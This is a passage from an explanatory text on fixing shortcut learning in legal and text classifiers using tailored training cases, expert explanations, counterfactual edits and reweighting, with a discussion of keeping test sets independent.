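The 2023 study of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights tested the same repair on a larger rule and on imperfect data. In this rule, 32 facts determine 14 intermediate findings, which determine the five issues that must all hold for a violation. Steging and colleagues generated artificial cases because legal experts would have had to annotate each real judgment by hand to extract the 32 facts.

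They trained one set of networks on 5,000 cases in which the non-violations failed at least one issue, and another set on 5,000 cases in which the non-violations failed exactly one. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, averaged over 100 runs and multiplied by 100.

| Test set | Multi-failure training | Single-failure training |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
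| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

The two hardest issues improved most, as did the influence SHAP assigned to their facts. The regular score also rose, unlike in the welfare experiments.

The networks trained on tailored data did better at every training-set size the researchers tried, from 10 to 40,000 cases. Their lead was largest for small sets, which is encouraging for law, where labelled collections are usually small. It shrank with more data mainly because both kinds of network were approaching a perfect score.

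To imitate inconsistent records, the researchers reversed a share of the facts at random and kept the original verdicts. Tailored data gave better scores on the regular test when fewer than about 30% of the facts were wrong, and on the issue tests when up to about 40% were wrong. At 30%, an average case has about ten wrong facts, and the researchers consider that many errors uncommon in practice.

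At moderate error rates, the advantage of tailored data evidently outweighed its greater vulnerability to such errors. When a case fails only one issue, a single reversed fact can make that issue hold, so the case meets all five issues but still has the label "no violation". A case that fails three issues would still be correctly labelled after one such reversal.

To create incomplete records, they replaced a share of the facts with 0.5, halfway between false and true. Networks trained on tailored data did better at every level until all the facts were missing, when no network could do better than chance.

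Steging and colleagues point out several limits. They had the complete rule, and a program that applied it directly would have beaten every network. They tested each kind of imperfection separately, although real records can be small, inconsistent and incomplete at once. It might have been more realistic to reverse verdicts instead of facts, and to remove only irrelevant facts, since a court would normally know the important ones. The experiments also depend on a generator that can produce any case on demand, so an office with a fixed archive has to get its contrary cases some other way.

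### Asking an expert about the mistakes

One way is to let the learning program find the cases that need attention. *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar et al., 2006) did this with 2,400 multi-failure welfare cases and CN2, a program that learns if-then rules. Bench-Capon, a co-author, knew the benefit's conditions, but the colleagues who ran CN2 did not.

CN2 first produced six rules that were right on 99% of the test cases, but none of them included distance. Four covered capital, age, absence and marriage, one covered a single pair of missing contributions, and one wrongly refused everybody over 89.

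The researchers then repeatedly split the training data, found the case that CN2 misclassified most often and asked an expert why that claimant should fail. For the first such case, the expert said that three particular contributions were missing. The program then had to learn at least one rule that covered the case and contained those reasons. When the expert explained that an in-patient's spouse lived too far away, the program learned a distance rule, and the false rule about people over 89 disappeared.

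After the seventh round, no training case was misclassified consistently enough to need an explanation. The final eleven rules misclassified one of 720 test cases. They included both halves of the distance condition, with the limit at 735 instead of 750 (the data used a different scale). Five of the rules approximated the ten needed for contributions.

The explanations also gave some protection against wrong labels. The researchers replaced the outcomes of 20% of the training cases with random ones, which made about a tenth of all outcomes wrong. Accuracy on clean test cases was 92.0% with the explanations and 88.7% without. However, the explained cases stayed free of errors, which may have helped.

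The final rules still did not mention sex. In the archive, every man aged 60 to 64 who should have failed on age also failed another condition, so the program classified them all correctly and never queried their cases. A procedure that starts from misclassified cases in an archive can find a rarely tested condition, but it cannot find one that no case tests. Testing the program on otherwise eligible men aged 60 to 64 would have exposed the missing condition immediately.

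This method requires a program that learns explicit rules, so developers cannot apply it directly to a neural network. They could still choose cases the same way and turn each of the expert's explanations into new training cases that fail only for the stated reason.

### Editing real texts

For text, people can write the missing cases by editing existing ones. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

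Such edits remove accidental associations between words and labels. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative label and "romantic" a positive one. The workers reversed the verdicts but left the genres unchanged, so these words no longer predicted the label in the combined data.

The table compares 3,400 original reviews with another set of 3,400, half of them edited. Bi-LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text in both directions. The last three columns show the models' results on other kinds of writing.

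| Model | Training reviews | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | Original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 65.9% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| Bi-LSTM | Half edited | 81.5% | 92.0% | 82.7% | 68.7% | 86.2% |
| BERT | Original | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT | Half edited | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

The largest gains for the older network were on edited reviews, but both models also improved on texts that no crowd worker had touched.

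Later results have been mixed, especially for natural language inference. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited data did not improve generalization and could make models less robust to difficult examples. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) used edits written by language models, which generally made models more robust at classifying topics but less robust at inference in English. Edits in several languages did help with inference in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

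The quality of the edits is part of the explanation. In *Macro* (2026), only one of three sources of machine-written edits improved accuracy on both tasks tested, and another lowered it on both. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies models that judge what a text says about one feature of a product or service. Edits that a language model wrote from a simple prompt raised accuracy on edited test pairs from 62.8% to 68.7%, and edits that had passed a set of checks raised it further. The simple edits raised ordinary accuracy only from 87.2% to 87.6%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed most of the benefit.

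Small edits also keep the new texts close to the old ones. *CoBA* (2025) criticises this lack of variety, and Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) allowed much larger changes in *NeuroCounterfactuals* to increase it. In some settings, their machine-written reviews were better training data than the human edits.

### Giving rare cases more weight

A developer who cannot write new cases can give more weight to some of the existing ones. Group DRO, a common method, divides the training data into groups, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain, and during training gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst. It requires a group label for every case. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model, treats the cases that model gets wrong as the rare group, and gives them extra weight when training a second model.

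JTT loses some accuracy because it lacks the labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) compares methods by their accuracy on the worst group. On pictures of birds in which the background usually predicts the answer, Group DRO scored 91.4% and JTT 86.7%. On natural language inference, they scored 77.7% and 72.6%. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) likewise finds that methods with access to labels for the shortcut clearly improve on ordinary training.

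Reweighting works much less well when the rare group is tiny. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used training sets of 800 images with only eight in each rare group. In one task, the network had to tell dark squares from bright ones, and the background's brightness usually matched the square's. Before any repair, the network had memorised the eight exceptions, so it classified every training image correctly but got only 1.8% of new images right in its worst group.

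They compared Group DRO with two other repair methods. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group. Counterfactual knowledge distillation generates altered images that change the network's answer, obtains the correct labels from a teacher, and adds the images the network misclassified to the training data. The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups.

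| Task and misleading clue | No repair | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Tissue samples; hospital's colour cast, two rare groups | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Tissue samples; hospital's colour cast, one rare group | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

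Adding generated images usually helped more than giving extra weight to existing ones, but not in the last row. The comparison somewhat favours the generated images. Their teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert, and Bender helped to develop the method. Retraining the last layer normally uses images held back from the original training, but here none could be held back.

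The welfare data shows why eight cases may be too few. A set of 2,400 multi-failure cases contains only one or two claimants who fail on age alone. If a developer multiplied their weight by a hundred, the network could satisfy the training procedure by recognising those individuals. A set of 50,000 cases contains about 29 such claimants, which gives reweighting more examples to use. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that the groups shrink further when there are several shortcuts at once. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cautions that even where reweighting raises scores, the gains may not last when the data change substantially.

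### Training to the test

All these repairs make a high score on the original test weaker evidence that the network has learned the condition, and the welfare experiments show this most clearly. The age set consists of eligible claimants and claimants who fail on age alone, and single-failure training data contains both kinds. Before retraining, the age set was unlike anything common in the training data, so a high score would have been strong evidence that the network had learned the age condition. After retraining, the age score is closer to ordinary held-out accuracy.

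The improvement is still real, because a network that refuses 98% of otherwise eligible claimants who are too young does respond to age when the other conditions are met. But single-failure tests don't show how it treats claimants who fail more than one condition. A classifier that approved anyone who failed an even number of conditions, including zero, would score 100% on every condition test set and still approve a claimant who is both too young and too rich. A network is unlikely to learn exactly this rule, but a single-failure test could not detect it.

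Edited text has the same weakness, and a model may be able to distinguish it from the original text. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to separate edited film reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When BERT was trained on only one kind of review, it also did better on that kind than on the other.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, measured how much of the improvement depends on this match. They sorted edited sentence pairs by the kind of edit, then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on one kind and tested it on others. Every training set had 1,400 pairs.

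| Training pairs | Tested on swapped words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no edits | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Swapped words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on examples with inserted words raised the score on inserted words by more than four points but lowered the score on negation by 14 points. A developer who tested only on inserted words would have seen the improvement and missed the drop.

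Joshi and He explain the loss with a simple linear model. Suppose an editor turns "the children are eating" into "the children are drinking", so that the sentence no longer follows from the premise. The number of children stays the same while the label changes, which makes numbers look irrelevant, although changing "two" to "three" would also have reversed the answer. In their model, edits that change only some of the relevant features can do more harm than good. If the strength of all the relevant features adds up to 1, training on edits gives a larger error than training without them whenever

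```
strength of the edited features < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77
```

The exact figure depends on the model's simplifying assumptions, but the same thing could happen to a benefits office. If it trained a network only on approved claims and copies of them with the age changed to 40, every claimant in the data would be the patient's spouse, so the network could fit the data without learning the spouse condition. The office should keep its old refusals in the training data and repeat the tests for all six conditions, not just age.

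### Keeping an independent check

The regular test set becomes more useful after retraining, because it now differs from the training data. In the Article 6 study, the regular test cases resembled the original networks' training data, yet the networks trained on tailored data scored higher on them, so the similarity between training and test data cannot explain the result. In the welfare experiment with 50,000 cases, the retrained networks scored 99.64% on the regular test set, which means that they approved at most 0.7% of the ineligible claimants, most of whom failed several conditions.

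However, only about 7% of the ineligible claimants in regular data fail exactly two conditions, so a tester can build a separate set of them. The benefit's six conditions form 15 pairs, and testing 100 claimants who fail each pair would show whether the network approves, for example, people who are too young and live at the wrong distance. None of these claimants would resemble the single-failure training cases, and all of them would be ineligible. The set also needs eligible claimants, because a network that refused everyone would otherwise get a perfect score.

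The developer can also leave some of the circumstances in which a condition fails out of the training data. For example, the developer could add claimants who are too young to the training data only if they visit an in-patient, then test the network on claimants who are too young and visit an out-patient. The age condition is the same for both groups, so a network that has learned it should refuse the second group too.

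Such a division is essential for Dutch tort law, where only 16 of the 1,024 possible cases fail on imputability alone. If the developer adds all 16 to the training data, the network can memorise them, and none are left for the test. Adding eight and testing on the other eight would show whether the network can apply the condition to cases it has not seen, although eight cases give only a rough score.

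For text, the tester can follow Joshi and He and test the model on kinds of edits that the training data does not contain, or on texts from a different source. Training on edited film reviews improved results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp reviews, but training on edited data did not help with inference. When Joshi and He tested RoBERTa on sentence pairs from a different collection, it scored 70.0% after training on edited data and 73.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

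Each time a developer uses test results to choose new training cases, the tests influence the network more, even if no test case is copied into the training data. It helps to have someone else write a final test set without seeing the added cases, and to use that set only once. It needs enough cases of every kind. Delzer and Bender chose between versions of their networks using validation sets with two images per rare group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and they found the choice unreliable.
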